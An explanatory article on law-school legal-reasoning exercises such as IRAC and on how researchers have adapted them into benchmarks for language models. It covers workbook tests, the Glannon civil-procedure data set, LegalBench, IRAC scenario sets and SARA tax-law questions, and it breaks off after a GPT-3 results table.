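# Testing AI systems with law-school exercises in statutory and analogical reasoning

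## What do law students practise when they practise legal reasoning?

Legal reasoning means deciding what the law implies for a particular set of facts. American law schools teach it largely through exercises in which a student reads a short account of a dispute together with some law (a rule, an earlier court decision, a statute) and writes out who should win and why. In recent years researchers have given similar exercises to language models, AI systems such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which train on large amounts of text and answer written questions. Interpreting the scores requires knowing what the exercises ask for. Some have a correct answer that a computer program could check, but many have no such answer, and law teachers never intended them to.

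An invented case shows the difference. Dana, who has a sprained ankle, rides a stand-up electric scooter to work along the main path of Elm Park, a public park. The scooter weighs 14 kilograms and can reach 15 miles an hour, though Dana keeps it to 8. A warden fines Dana $50, and Dana contests the fine.

### The four steps of IRAC

Most American law students learn to write an analysis in four steps: Issue, Rule, Application, and Conclusion (IRAC). Suppose that under Elm Park's rules, anyone who rides a motor-driven device on a park path must pay a $50 fine.

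The issue is the legal question the writer has to answer, here whether Dana must pay. The rule is what the law requires, and a careful writer breaks it into parts: riding, a motor-driven device, and a park path. In the application, the writer matches each part in turn to the facts. Dana rode the scooter, the scooter has an electric motor, and the main path is a park path. The conclusion is the answer to the legal question, here that Dana owes $50.

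The underlying argument is a deduction: every case with certain features falls into a legal category, this case has those features, so this case falls into the category. If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

Teachers vary the formula. Some put the conclusion first (CRAC), and others add a step between rule and application in which the writer describes earlier cases (CREAC). They also disagree about how useful the formula is. *Taking an Exam*, Barbara Glesner Fines's chapter for CALI, a nonprofit publisher of law-school materials, treats IRAC as little more than good organisation and places nearly all the emphasis on application. In her view, the most common error is to state conclusions without the steps that lead to them. *Getting to Maybe* (Fischl and Paul, 2023), a guide to law exams, is openly hostile to any rigid multi-step formula for legal reasoning. This objection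 matters to anyone who marks by the four headings, because an answer can have all four parts in the right order without making a worthwhile argument.

### Rule, case and statute

Workbooks group exercises by the kind of law they give the student. A well-developed example is *Legal Analysis* (Hill and Vukadin, 2017), a collection by two law professors at Texas Southern University who believe that all law students could master legal analysis with more practice. The second edition has 118 exercises. The legal scholar Lee Peoples has since tested language models on exercises of this kind.

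| Type of exercise | Beginning | Intermediate | Skilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday problems with no law in them | – | – | – | 9 |
| Rule-based reasoning | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Analogical reasoning | 8 | 11 | 11 | 30 |
| Statutory analysis | 8 | 10 | 7 | 25 |
| Statutes with legislative history | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Short exercises for one class | – | – | – | 8 |
| Short exercises with reading beforehand | – | – | – | 10 |

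The stories become more complicated, the cases and statutes more numerous and the answers longer as the labels go from Beginning to Skilled. The labels therefore describe the material rather than pass rates. Every exercise has an annotated sample answer, printed in the book for even-numbered exercises and in a teachers' manual for odd-numbered ones. Hill and Vukadin tell beginners that their answers may differ from the samples as long as they follow the same structure. That is sensible advice for students, but it means the samples are not the kind of answer key a test-maker would want.

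**Rule-based** exercises supply a rule and a story, and the student needs no background in the subject and cites no authorities. Dana's case under the $50 rule is one of these, and it has one right answer. A rule like "no vehicles in the park", the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's famous example, can leave the answer open. A student might call a scooter a vehicle because it carries a person on wheels, but so does a pram. The student can argue from ordinary speech or from the purpose of the ban, which might be pedestrian safety or quiet. Two students can reach opposite conclusions and both deserve high marks, so the grader can judge only the quality of the argument.

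**Analogical** exercises supply one or more earlier cases, or precedents. Suppose a court has already applied "no vehicles in the park" twice. In *Lowe* it held that a petrol moped was a vehicle, because the moped could move fast among people on foot. In *Ortiz* it held that a motorised wheelchair was not, because its user could not otherwise visit the park. The warden will compare Dana's scooter to the moped, because each has a motor and carries a rider faster than anyone walks. Dana will look for a distinction, which is a difference that gives a reason not to follow the earlier case. For example, the moped weighed 90 kilograms and could reach 40 miles an hour. Dana will also rely on *Ortiz* because of the ankle, and the warden will reply that Dana was only crossing the park on the way to work and could have gone round it.

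Some questions about these materials have right answers. The court in *Lowe* held that the moped was a vehicle and gave speed as its reason. If another rider is fined for riding an identical moped, the fine stands. But the argument about Dana, unlike the deduction, doesn't guarantee its conclusion. The argument is that the earlier case had certain features and fell into the category, so this case, which has the same features, does too. That follows only if the shared features are the ones that mattered, and any two things share an unlimited number of features.

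*Analogy Exercises for Teaching Legal Reasoning* (Suber, 1988) presents a drill that isolates this difficulty. Suber, a philosopher at Earlham College, adapted it from puzzles by Douglas Hofstadter and left out the law altogether. The student is a judge on the second day of a very simple legal system. The only precedent is the court's decision on the first day to circle the first 4 in the string 1 2 3 4 5 4 3 2 1. The next case is 5 4 3 2 1 2 3 4 5, and the judge must circle the number that makes the best analogy and state a rule to justify the choice.

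One could circle the first 4, on the rule "pick the first 4", or the first 2, because the circled number in the precedent stood just to the left of the point where the series turned. The second 4 fits the rule "pick the 4 in the ascending part". The first 5 fits a rule to pick the left-hand occurrence of the largest number that appears more than once. Suber lists six such answers and adds that many more are possible. The rules all fit the precedent and give different answers only in the new case. Suber claims more generally that a case has no single rule, because what counts as essential in it depends on the later case for which a lawyer wants to use it.

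The drill has six levels. At the first three levels, students decide each new string and give a rule, then find several rules that support different answers, then argue that one answer is the strongest. At the fourth, a student invents a new string whose best answer breaks the rule a partner has just proposed, and keeps doing so for as long as possible. At the fifth, every decision becomes a precedent for the next. At the sixth, the student looks for a theory that reconciles all the answers fixed by some authority, such as a class vote. A second type of puzzle doesn't give students a set of answers to choose from. For example, if justice converts ACB to ABC, what does it convert VSUT to? Swapping the second and third letters gives VUST, swapping the last two gives VSTU, and alphabetical order gives STUV.

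Suber concedes that the drill leaves out the content of real precedents, so students working with number strings can't appeal to values such as the safety of pedestrians. A lawyer who knows what values the courts hold can predict their decisions better than one who only sees patterns.

**Statutory** exercises supply the text of a written law. Here is one for Elm Park:

1. No person may operate a vehicle in a public park.
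2. "Vehicle" means any motorised device that can carry a person.
3. Section 1 does not apply to (a) a device with a top speed of 10 miles an hour or less, or (b) a device in use as a mobility aid.

The definition in section 2 settles whether the scooter is a vehicle, which was the difficult question under the five-word rule. The scooter has a motor and can carry a person, so it is a vehicle, whatever people ordinarily call it. Dana operated it in a public park, so section 1 applies unless an exception does. Exception (a) is easy to misread because Dana was riding at 8 miles an hour, but it depends on the scooter's top speed, which is 15, so it does not apply. A student's answer to each question so far is either right or wrong.

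Exception (b) is different because Dana can argue that the scooter served as a crutch that morning. The warden can answer that "mobility aid" ordinarily means equipment for disabled people, and that if a sore ankle is enough, far too many scooters will qualify. A student who remembers *Ortiz* will cite it here, which shows how the types overlap. Hill and Vukadin supply court decisions, and sometimes regulations, with their statutory exercises because these influence how lawyers read the text. Another chapter adds legislative history, the record of how a statute was passed. Suber went further and assumed that lawyers use the same analogical reasoning on statutes as on cases, but admitted that a longer essay would have to qualify this.

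### The final exam and the grading curve

Law school exams give students much less help than the practice exercises that lead up to them. According to *Exam-Writing Instruction in a Classroom Near You*, most law professors set issue-spotting essays. The University of Illinois tells prospective students that an issue-spotter is a fact pattern that reads like a fictional story. The student must find all the legal issues in it, state the relevant rules and apply them, and the exam usually determines the whole course grade. Students usually have to know the rules from their own preparation because, according to CALI's *Preparing For and Taking Exams*, an exam question only occasionally includes the law that applies.

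Fischl and Paul give an example from property law. In the imaginary land of Oz, Katie Mathews shows her house to the Bradys, who mention that they will send their children to the local school. Mathews replies, truthfully, that her own three children went there. She does not add that a fellow student once beat her eldest son badly. After the sale, a student at the school stabs the Bradys' daughter, and the Bradys sue to undo the purchase.

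Traditional law lets a seller stay silent about problems as long as they don't lie. Many states now require sellers to disclose facts about the property that a buyer cannot readily observe and that materially affect its value. Fischl and Paul want the student to find and argue through each ambiguity: which approach the courts of Oz take, whether a beating at a school is a fact about a house, whether it lowers the house's value when some buyers have young children and others have none, and whether a court would reverse a completed sale or only award money. They think an answer that only lists these ambiguities would pass at virtually any law school but would at best put its writer in the lower middle of the class.

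Some old evidence suggests that graders reward argument. *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970) analysed essays by 79 students at 16 law schools who had all answered the same Contracts exam question. Students tended to get high grades when they wrote about major issues instead of minor ones and when they argued both sides. The study was small and covered only one question, but its finding agrees with the advice still given in exam guides.

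Some professors mark with a rubric, a list of points or criteria for checking a written answer. According to Seattle University School of Law's *Understanding the Law School Exam*, a rubric usually assigns points to each issue, statement of a rule and piece of analysis, and the professor adds them up. Borman notes in an article on how law professors grade that a rubric can have twenty categories and subcategories or only a few criteria.

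Most schools convert the total score into a grade using a curve, which sets grades by a student's rank in the class and not by a fixed standard. Under Georgetown Law's *Grading Instructions for Spring 2026 Exam Courses* (2026), professors enter raw scores against anonymous exam numbers before they see the names and choose letter grades. In a required first-year course, the targets are 1% A+, 17% A, 20% A-, 39% B+ and 23% B, with at most 5% of the class below that. The grading software checks the distribution before the professor submits it.

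Law schools set different grading curves. At the University of Texas School of Law, the average first-year grade must fall between 3.25 and 3.35, about a B+, according to the school's *General Information*. Michigan State University College of Law's *Grade Curve Policy* sets a first-year target of 3.00, a B. The same exam answer would therefore earn a higher grade at Texas than at Michigan State if it ranked in the middle of the class at both schools.

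Law schools use grading curves because some professors grade more strictly than others. Tully (2025), in *Behind the Curve*, recounts studies that Ben Wood made at Columbia Law School a century ago. In 1918–19 nearly 40% of the grades in one first-year course were Ds or Fs, compared with fewer than 10% in another, although at least 95% of the students were the same people. Even so, most schools made curves compulsory only after 1996. When Tully collected the published policies of 186 law schools in 2024, 122 required some form of curve in first-year courses, 20 recommended one and 16 mixed the two. A curve evens out differences between strict and lenient professors, but an employer can learn from a curved B+ only roughly where a student stood in one class, not how many issues the student found or how good the arguments were.

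### Terms from AI testing

In research on language models, a prompt is the text that a person gives to a model. For Dana's case, it might contain the facts, the three sections of the statute and a question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt asks the model to write out its steps before its conclusion. An instruction to answer in IRAC form has much the same effect. An item is one test question, together with its facts and law. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI systems. "Does exception (a) cover Dana's scooter?" would make a convenient item because a program can check a yes-or-no answer, but the same question about exception (b) needs a rubric and someone to apply it.

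To compare a model with people, researchers need a human baseline, which is the scores of a defined group of people on the same items, marked in the same way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for measuring AI against human abilities, says that people and systems should have the same instructions, response format and access to tools, and recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That group would set a low bar for legal exercises, since hardly any of its members would have practised them, so law students are the more natural choice. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks and their construct validity (the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim), lists 146 with a human baseline of any sort and 305 without.

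## How have law-school exercises been turned into tests for AI?

The simplest way to test a language model with a law-school exercise is to paste the exercise into a prompt and have a law teacher mark the answer. Lee Peoples did this with seven workbook exercises in 2024. Because someone has to read every answer, the method is impractical for hundreds of items. For larger tests, researchers have turned a student study guide into questions with an answer key, or have asked legal professionals to write small tasks that are quick to mark. Tests that are easier to mark are less like what students do in class.

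### Seven exercises from a workbook

Peoples (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Analysis*, tested whether language models can write an IRAC analysis. Peoples took seven fact situations from an exercise book for legal research and writing, according to Kristina Niedringhaus's 2026 review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Two tested rule-based reasoning, at the beginning and skilled levels, and two tested analogical reasoning. The other three were statutory exercises at the beginning, intermediate and skilled levels. Peoples looked more closely at statutes because earlier studies had found that models tend to hallucinate when analysing them.

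The types and levels match those in Hill and Vukadin's *Legal Analysis*, so that workbook is probably the source, although Niedringhaus does not name it. If so, Peoples used seven of the 80 exercises in its chapters on rules, cases and statutes. Peoples anonymised the exercises, which should make it harder for a model to match them with copies in its training text. The facts and the law presumably stayed much the same, though, so the protection is only partial. Peoples also told the systems not to train on the prompts. At best, that keeps the exercises out of future models, since it can't remove anything a model has already learned.

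In April and May 2024, Peoples tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot 365, a lightweight version of Google's Gemini, and Lexis+ AI, a legal research product that had come out only six or seven months earlier. Newer models have long since replaced all five, so the results don't show what current systems can do.

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. Peoples made the draw less random by using a low temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely candidates, and nucleus sampling, which discards the unlikely ones. For example, if four candidates have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% and the threshold is 80%, the model draws only from the first two. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples. Peoples also tried instructing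 the model to work step by step.

Peoples assessed the answers in eight categories. Six concern the analysis: whether the answer relied on the sources as instructed, identified the issue, stated the rule, applied it, reached the correct conclusion, and stated its conclusion with certainty. The other two are whether the system responded correctly to the chain-of-thought prompt and whether it hallucinated.

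Most of these categories would be familiar from ordinary grading rubrics, but the one for certainty is harder to justify. Dana's scooter is plainly too fast for the slow-device exception, so an answer that hedges on that point is weak. But whether the scooter is a mobility aid is an open question, and a cautious answer may be better than one that expresses no doubt. Peoples lists both an inability to commit to answers and false confidence among the models' faults, and marking for certainty penalises the first but may reward the second.

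Claude had the highest total score and Lexis+ AI the lowest, but the order varied by exercise. On the beginning rule exercise, Copilot did best and Claude came second with an answer that lacked some detail. On the skilled rule exercise, Claude did best, Lexis+ AI came second with an answer less certain than the others', and Copilot did worst. Niedringhaus doesn't rank the tools on the two analogical exercises.

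On the statutory exercises, all five systems did reasonably well at the beginning level, worse at the intermediate level, and worse again at the skilled level. Only Lexis+ AI mentioned an important state rule that the beginning exercise had left out, though the same answer also cited a rule irrelevant to the facts. A practising lawyer would welcome the missing rule, but a marker checking whether the answer relied on the supplied sources might have to deduct points for it.

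Chain-of-thought prompting improved the answers from Claude, Copilot and Gemini, especially in the more complicated scenarios. GPT-3.5 and Lexis+ AI did not improve in the same way.

The decline on statutes fits the workbook's labels, since skilled exercises have longer stories and more law. But it rests on one exercise at each level. If the skilled exercise contained an unusually awkward statute, all five systems would do badly on it, and only testing with more exercises, rather than more systems, could reveal the problem.

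The same difficulty affects the study's most striking number, the 57% hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI. Four of the other systems hallucinated once or not at all. Four out of seven is 57.1%, so Lexis+ AI almost certainly hallucinated on four of the seven exercises, and one more or one fewer would have moved its rate by 14 percentage points. Even if the exercises were a random sample of all such exercises, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 18% to 90%. For a system with no hallucinations in seven exercises, the interval would still extend to 41%. Peoples points out that another study from May 2024, mostly of specialised legal tools, found that Lexis+ AI had the lowest hallucination rate of the systems it covered. Peoples suggests that Lexis+ AI may have done worse here because it draws on much less data than the general-purpose models,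 but seven exercises are too few to confirm this.

Test results are also noisy because a system may answer the same question differently the next time. Peoples warns that researchers who repeat an identical prompt will never get the same response. Changes in wording matter little, but sometimes the conclusion changes too. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 questions from real two-party disputes to leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They asked each question several times with the temperature at zero, the least random setting, and the models sometimes found for different parties on the same question. These questions were hard, so answers to a beginning workbook exercise might be steadier, but a mark for a single answer still depends partly on luck.

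Peoples's method keeps most of the classroom exercise: a complete story, some law, and a written analysis that a teacher reads. Niedringhaus describes Peoples as assessing the results and mentions no second marker or student answers. Without students' scores on the same seven exercises, marked on the same eight categories, nobody can tell whether the fall from beginning to skilled was steeper for the models than for first-year students.

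### A study guide with an answer key

Multiple-choice questions remove most of the work of marking. *The Legal Argument Reasoning Task in Civil Procedure* (Bongard, Held and Habernal, 2022) takes its questions from *The Glannon Guide to Civil Procedure*, a study guide on the rules for conducting a lawsuit. The guide's writer, Joseph Glannon of Suffolk University, and its publisher gave permission. In each of the 25 chapters, Glannon introduces a point of law, asks a question with three to five possible answers, and explains why each answer is right or wrong.

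In one question, Yasuda, from Oregon, sues Boyle, from Idaho, in an Oregon state court. Ten days later Boyle moves the case to federal court, a step known as removal. Five days after that, Boyle objects that the court has no personal jurisdiction, meaning no power over Boyle as a defendant. The correct answer is that Boyle keeps the right to object, and that the federal court should dismiss the case if Boyle is not subject to personal jurisdiction in Oregon. A tempting wrong answer is that Boyle keeps the right to object but the objection will fail, because federal courts have broader power over defendants than state courts do.

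Glannon's introduction gives nearly all the law a reader needs here, explaining that removal does not waive the objection and that a federal court's reach is generally the same as the state court's. The question is therefore closer to a rule-based workbook exercise than to a final exam, where students must already know the rules. It still isn't trivial, since Glannon says he has stumped a great many students with this point, and the wrong answers match mistakes that students make.

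To turn the book into a data set, Bongard and colleagues extracted most of the text with a program and identified the correct answers by hand from Glannon's explanations. They then split each question into several items, each containing the introduction, the question and one possible answer, which the model has to label as correct or incorrect. They left out answers that make no sense in isolation, such as "None of the answers are correct", and ended up with 918 items. Since Glannon tends to put harder questions at the end of a chapter, they used the last 10% of each chapter's questions as the test set.

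After the questions were split, a model could no longer compare the answers and choose the best, as a student can. A model that is given the answers one at a time can accept all of them, even when they contradict one another. This happened with a question about Carson, who sues Herrera for breach of contract in July 2006, a week before the three-year time limit runs out. A year later, Carson asks to add a consumer-protection claim from the same dispute. That type of claim has a two-year limit.

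Under a doctrine called relation back, a court can treat a late claim as if the plaintiff had filed it with the original complaint. This does not help Carson. If the three-year limit was about to expire in July 2006, then the dispute began in July 2003 and the two-year limit had expired by July 2005, a year before Carson filed the original complaint. The correct answer is therefore that the claim is too late even if it relates back. Legal-BERT, a small language model that other researchers had trained on legal text, labelled all four answers correct, including two that say the claim is not too late.

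The split also makes the scores easy to misread. Of the 91 items in the test set, 73 pair a question with an incorrect answer, so a program that labels every answer incorrect is right 80.2% of the time. Some versions of the models Bongard and colleagues trained scored exactly that. Their best version of Legal-BERT had a lower accuracy, 76.9%, even though it had learned to identify some correct answers. It labelled 21 answers correct, including 9 of the 18 that were.

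For this reason Bongard and colleagues use macro F1. For each label, F1 combines two proportions: how many of the items given the label should have it, and how many of the items that should have the label receive it. Macro F1 is the average over the two labels. The program that labels every answer "incorrect" gets an F1 of 89% for "incorrect" and 0% for "correct", so its macro F1 is 44.5%. The best Legal-BERT gets 65.7%. Bongard and colleagues also checked whether the wording gave answers away, by measuring how similar each answer was to the rest of the text. They found little sign of this in most of the data, but in the test set the method picked the correct answer noticeably more often than guessing would. They left a human baseline for future work, so the 65.7% can't yet be compared with a student score.

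The organisers of SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, used the data for a contest in 2024. One entry, *eagerlearners at SemEval2024 Task 5* (2024), reports that this version had 848 items, still with one answer at a time, and that the test items did not include Glannon's explanations.

### Right answers and faulty steps

Three years after the data set appeared, a group at Arizona State University and Cisco restored 175 of Glannon's questions to multiple-choice form. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave five models these questions with the legal introductions and asked them to reason step by step. They checked each step as well as the final choice.

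Mishra and colleagues sort errors in the steps of an argument into three types. A misinterpretation is a mistake about the law, the facts or the question, and includes leaving out something relevant or applying only part of a rule. An irrelevant premise is a step that the argument doesn't need. A factual hallucination is a statement that contradicts or adds to the facts of the case. They also classify the conclusions, and count a correct choice after a faulty step as a separate type of error.

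| Model | Correct answer | Steps without error | Correct answer and no faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.1% | 62.3% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.1% | 49.3% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41.7% | 60.7% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 72.5% | 73.8% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 78.4% | 44.5% |

GPT-4o chose the correct answer to nearly three quarters of the questions, but fewer than half of its answers were both correct and free of faulty steps. Most of the faulty steps were misinterpretations. Mishra and colleagues think the high share of sound steps overstates the models' ability, because much of a typical answer only repeats the law and facts from the prompt. The errors are concentrated in the few steps that require an inference. For GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, the most common error at the conclusion was a correct choice after a faulty step. Mishra and colleagues suspect these models relied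 on patterns from similar examples in their training text.

This serious charge depends on how the answers were marked. Two undergraduate and two graduate students marked 120 answers, which four of the models had given to the same 30 questions. The students could refer to Glannon's explanations and needed 30 to 60 minutes for each answer. To mark the full set of 875 answers, Mishra and colleagues used GPT-4o as a model judge (a language model that marks other models' answers). GPT-4o also marked its own answers.

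The student markers found a much smaller gap than the model judge did between correct answers and correct answers with no faulty step. For GPT-4-turbo, they counted 60% of the answers as correct and 50% as correct with no faulty step, a gap of 10 points. Across the four models, their gaps ranged from 10 to 17 points, compared with 20 to 31 points in the table above, which uses the model judge's marks. The two sets of questions are different, which could explain part of this, but the students and the model judge also disagreed about the same answers. The students found 16 of GPT-4-turbo's 30 answers flawless from start to finish, and the model judge agreed about only 12 of those 16. The model judge also missed roughly one faulty step in ten, which would let some flawed answers pass, but wrongly flagging a single step is enough to disqualify a good answer. The real figure for GPT-4o is therefore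 probably higher than 44.5%.

One published example shows how strict the judge could be. Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and may or may not stay there to work. The question is whether she is domiciled in Colorado, which requires her to live there and intend to remain indefinitely. In law, "indefinitely" means only that she has no definite plan to leave, so she is domiciled there. The model reached this answer, but the judge marked one of its steps as a misinterpretation because it called Marla's intentions "somewhat ambiguous". Mishra and colleagues themselves call her plans ambiguous when they explain the case, and a law teacher might well have accepted the step.

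The plain accuracy figures are also uncertain. In a separate comparison in the same paper, GPT-4o scored 82.6%, also with step-by-step prompting and no worked examples. Surprisingly, adding one to three worked examples to the prompt lowered the scores of all three models in that comparison. Adding descriptions of common errors to the prompt helped a little, with gains of up to four percentage points for Llama-3-8B. In the same experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose with two styles of prompt and fell with two others.

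The study guide gives test-makers realistic stories, wrong answers that a teacher designed to catch students, and an answer key with an expert's explanations. But the model doesn't have to find the issue, remember the rule, or write an essay. Mishra and colleagues restored part of the written reasoning by grading its steps, though this again required someone to judge prose, which multiple choice avoids.

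### LegalBench and its 162 small tasks

LegalBench is a far larger project, and legal professionals helped design its tests from the start. The paper, *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), has forty authors from law and computer science and presents 162 tasks from 36 sources. Some are older data sets in a new format, and legal professionals wrote others by hand. Guha and colleagues asked contributors for tasks that would be useful in practice or that test a form of reasoning lawyers find interesting.

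Earlier models such as Legal-BERT needed a large set of labelled examples for every new task, and paying lawyers to label them was expensive. Newer models can attempt a task when given only a few examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. A law professor can therefore contribute a useful task without first producing a large training set.

Guha and colleagues complain that earlier benchmarks treated anything involving legal text as "legal reasoning", whereas lawyers distinguish many kinds. They sort the tasks into six types. Four follow IRAC: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts, and reaching a conclusion. The other two are interpretation and the analysis of rhetoric.

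They illustrate the four IRAC types with a federal lawsuit against a company called BusinessMart. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida, and has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work. A lawyer must identify the company's "principal place of business", which helps determine whether the court can hear the case. Under a Supreme Court decision, *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, this is the place where a company's senior officers direct and control its activities, so the answer is California.

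A student would go through all four steps in one paragraph. LegalBench treats them as separate abilities, so its scores would show if a model stated rules well but applied them badly. Rule recall is a useful addition because workbook exercises and Glannon's questions both supply the law, which final exams usually don't.

The LegalBench task on hearsay shows what a small task can and cannot test. Under American rules of evidence, hearsay is roughly a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Suppose that at the hearing about Dana's fine, the warden testifies that a jogger said, "Dana rode along the main path." This is hearsay if the warden wants to prove that Dana was on the path, because the jogger spoke outside the hearing and the testimony helps the warden only if the jogger's statement is true.

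If the dispute were instead about whether the jogger was conscious at the time, the same remark would not be hearsay, because it would show that the jogger was awake and talking whether or not Dana was on the path. A test question based on this example would give the evidence and the issue and ask whether the evidence is hearsay. The answer is yes in one case and no in the other, although the words are identical, so a model cannot succeed by looking for phrases such as "the jogger said". A program can mark thousands of these answers in seconds.

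This keeps a real part of the legal analysis that law students practise. But an exam in an evidence course would put the jogger's remark in a long story and leave the student to notice that it raised a hearsay problem. The student would then have to explain the answer and consider the many exceptions under which courts admit hearsay. A yes or no also shows only the conclusion. A model can be right half the time by guessing, and even one that has learned the definition may reach the right answer for a bad reason, as Mishra and colleagues found with Glannon's questions.

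Many LegalBench tasks have little to do with the classroom. Besides hearsay and personal jurisdiction, they cover contract clauses, privacy policies and companies' disclosures about their supply chains, and some come from SARA, a set of tax-law problems. That variety is useful to a law firm that wants to know whether a model can handle a particular task. But an average over all 162 tasks is a poor summary of how well a model does law-school exercises, and would hide the distinctions that the six types were meant to show. Guha and colleagues tested 20 models from 11 families in 2023, and newer models have since replaced those too.

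### Whole scenarios with the steps written out

Kang, Qu and colleagues (2023), at Monash University and Deakin University, objected to testing the steps of IRAC separately. In *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios*, they point out that an early version of LegalBench used different material for different steps and never covered one case from issue to conclusion. They built a set of 50 scenarios, each with a full analysis written by a law student in a form that both lawyers and programs can read.

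Twenty of the scenarios concern Malaysian contract law and come from tutorials, textbooks and exam questions. Law students wrote the other thirty, which all concern whether a child counts as a "dependent child" under an Australian statute. Kang and colleagues chose these areas partly because models were less likely to have memorised similar cases. The analyses average 9.3 steps for the Malaysian scenarios and 4.8 for the Australian ones. They also include assumptions. If a twenty-year-old's marital status is not given, for instance, the analysis can include the assumption that the person is single, and the conclusion can be revised if new facts appear.

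In one Malaysian scenario, Anna owes money to Bob and Jane. Her father pays Bob a quarter of the debt in return for a promise not to claim the rest, and Jane accepts a sweepstake ticket as full settlement. Bob and Jane then change their minds. ChatGPT replied that they might or might not be able to claim the money, depending on the circumstances. The marker noted that ChatGPT mentioned consideration, the legal term for what each side gives in exchange for a promise, but did little to apply it to the facts.

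Law students marked ChatGPT's full analyses of 40 scenarios, using criteria that Kang and colleagues based partly on law-school rubrics. They judged 37 of the analyses fluent but accepted the reasoning as correct and consistent in only two. Only one analysis cited the right statutes and cases in full. A hurried grader could easily have given such well-written answers too much credit.

ChatGPT did better when the prompt included a similar scenario with a student's analysis. The number of answers with acceptable reasoning rose from 2 to 15, and ten of the 15 were for Australian scenarios. Every Australian scenario asks the same question under the same few sections of a statute, so the student's analysis probably served as a template, and the gain is weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears. Breaking the legal question into smaller ones helped ChatGPT identify the relevant legal concepts,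 but only four answers had acceptable reasoning with this method.

Of the test sets built from classroom material, this one preserves the most of a written IRAC answer, although it gives the model the issue. It also includes analyses by students, but they wrote these as reference answers, with training, regular meetings and corrections from experts, so the analyses aren't a baseline for how a class would score under exam conditions. Kang and colleagues report that a single scenario can take even law professors and the best students several hours or days to analyse, which is why they avoided problems that span several areas of law, the kind that law professors like to set in exams.

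*Automating IRAC Analysis in Malaysian Contract Law using a Semi-Structured Knowledge Base* (2024) presents a follow-up data set that again pairs Malaysian contract scenarios with analyses by top law students. It adds a structured store of legal knowledge to help a model find the relevant rules, because everyday descriptions of a dispute often share few words with the statute that governs it. With this help, the share of relevant rules that appeared among a model's top five results rose by 60%.

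## Can a model apply a statute it has been given?

Peoples's three statutory exercises were too few to show how well language models apply statutes. Larger tests use questions that a program can mark, like the one about the top speed of Dana's scooter. The best-known set comes from American tax law, which is full of definitions, exceptions and calculations.

### How to write a question with one right answer

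Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA) in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They took nine sections of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, covering tax rates, marital status, dependents, deductions and employment. They cut very specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and made sure that the remaining sections refer only to one another, so a model never needs a section that SARA leaves out. They kept the original numbering, which is why SARA has a section 63(d) and a section 63(f) but no section 63(e).

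Holzenberger and colleagues wrote two short stories for each subsection, one in which it applies and one in which it does not. A law professor vetted the stories for coherence and plausibility. This produced 276 questions, 176 for training models and 100 for testing them. Because the questions come in pairs, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

SARA has the form of a classroom exercise, with a rule, a story and a question, but Holzenberger and colleagues wrote its questions to test computers rather than taking them from a workbook. SARA requires only the result, while a student would also have to write out an analysis.

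One question concerns section 7703(a)(2), under which a person legally separated from a spouse under a decree of divorce does not count as married. Alice and Bob married on April 5, 2012, and legally separated under a decree of divorce on September 16, 2017. The question asks whether section 7703(a)(2) applies to Alice for 2012. The other conditions are met, but the decree was not issued until 2017, so the answer is no. For 2018 the answer would be yes. A model that relies only on the word "divorce" would give the same answer for both years.

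Another 100 questions ask how much tax someone owes. Holzenberger and colleagues made them by combining the shorter stories and removing inconsistencies by hand. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, give an example in which Alice earns $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob has no income, and they file separate tax returns. The right answer is $6,621, which takes four steps:

1. Section 63 gives a married person who files separately a standard deduction of $3,000.
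2. Section 151 gives Alice an exemption of $2,000 for herself and another $2,000 for Bob, because he has no income and they are not filing jointly.
3. Subtracting this $7,000 from her income leaves a taxable income of $32,212.
4. Section 1 sets the tax at $2,767.50 plus 28% of the amount over $18,450, which comes to $6,620.86.

These are the dollar amounts in the text of the Code, without the yearly adjustments for inflation, so a real Alice would have owed a different sum.

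To show that the questions are solvable, Holzenberger and colleagues translated the statutes and stories by hand into the logic programming language Prolog. Each subsection became a rule with placeholders for things like the taxpayer and the year, and each story became a list of facts. The program answers every question correctly, though it needs a little knowledge that the statutes leave out, such as that a marriage ends when a spouse dies. This shows that the answers follow from the rules as the researchers read them. It is weaker evidence that other lawyers would read the rules the same way, since the same team produced the questions and the program.

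### GPT-3 and the tax code

The small language models of 2020 did about as well as guessing on SARA. Removing the statute hardly changed their scores, so they were evidently not using it. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) gave the 100 test questions to the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They left out the tax sums because GPT-3 handled large numbers badly. They tried ten set-ups, which differed in whether the prompt included the statute, worked examples, or the phrase "Let's think step by step", a simple form of chain-of-thought prompting.

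| Prompt | Correct out of 100, with the statute | Correct out of 100, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 71 | 38 |
| No examples, "step by step" | 65 | 49 |
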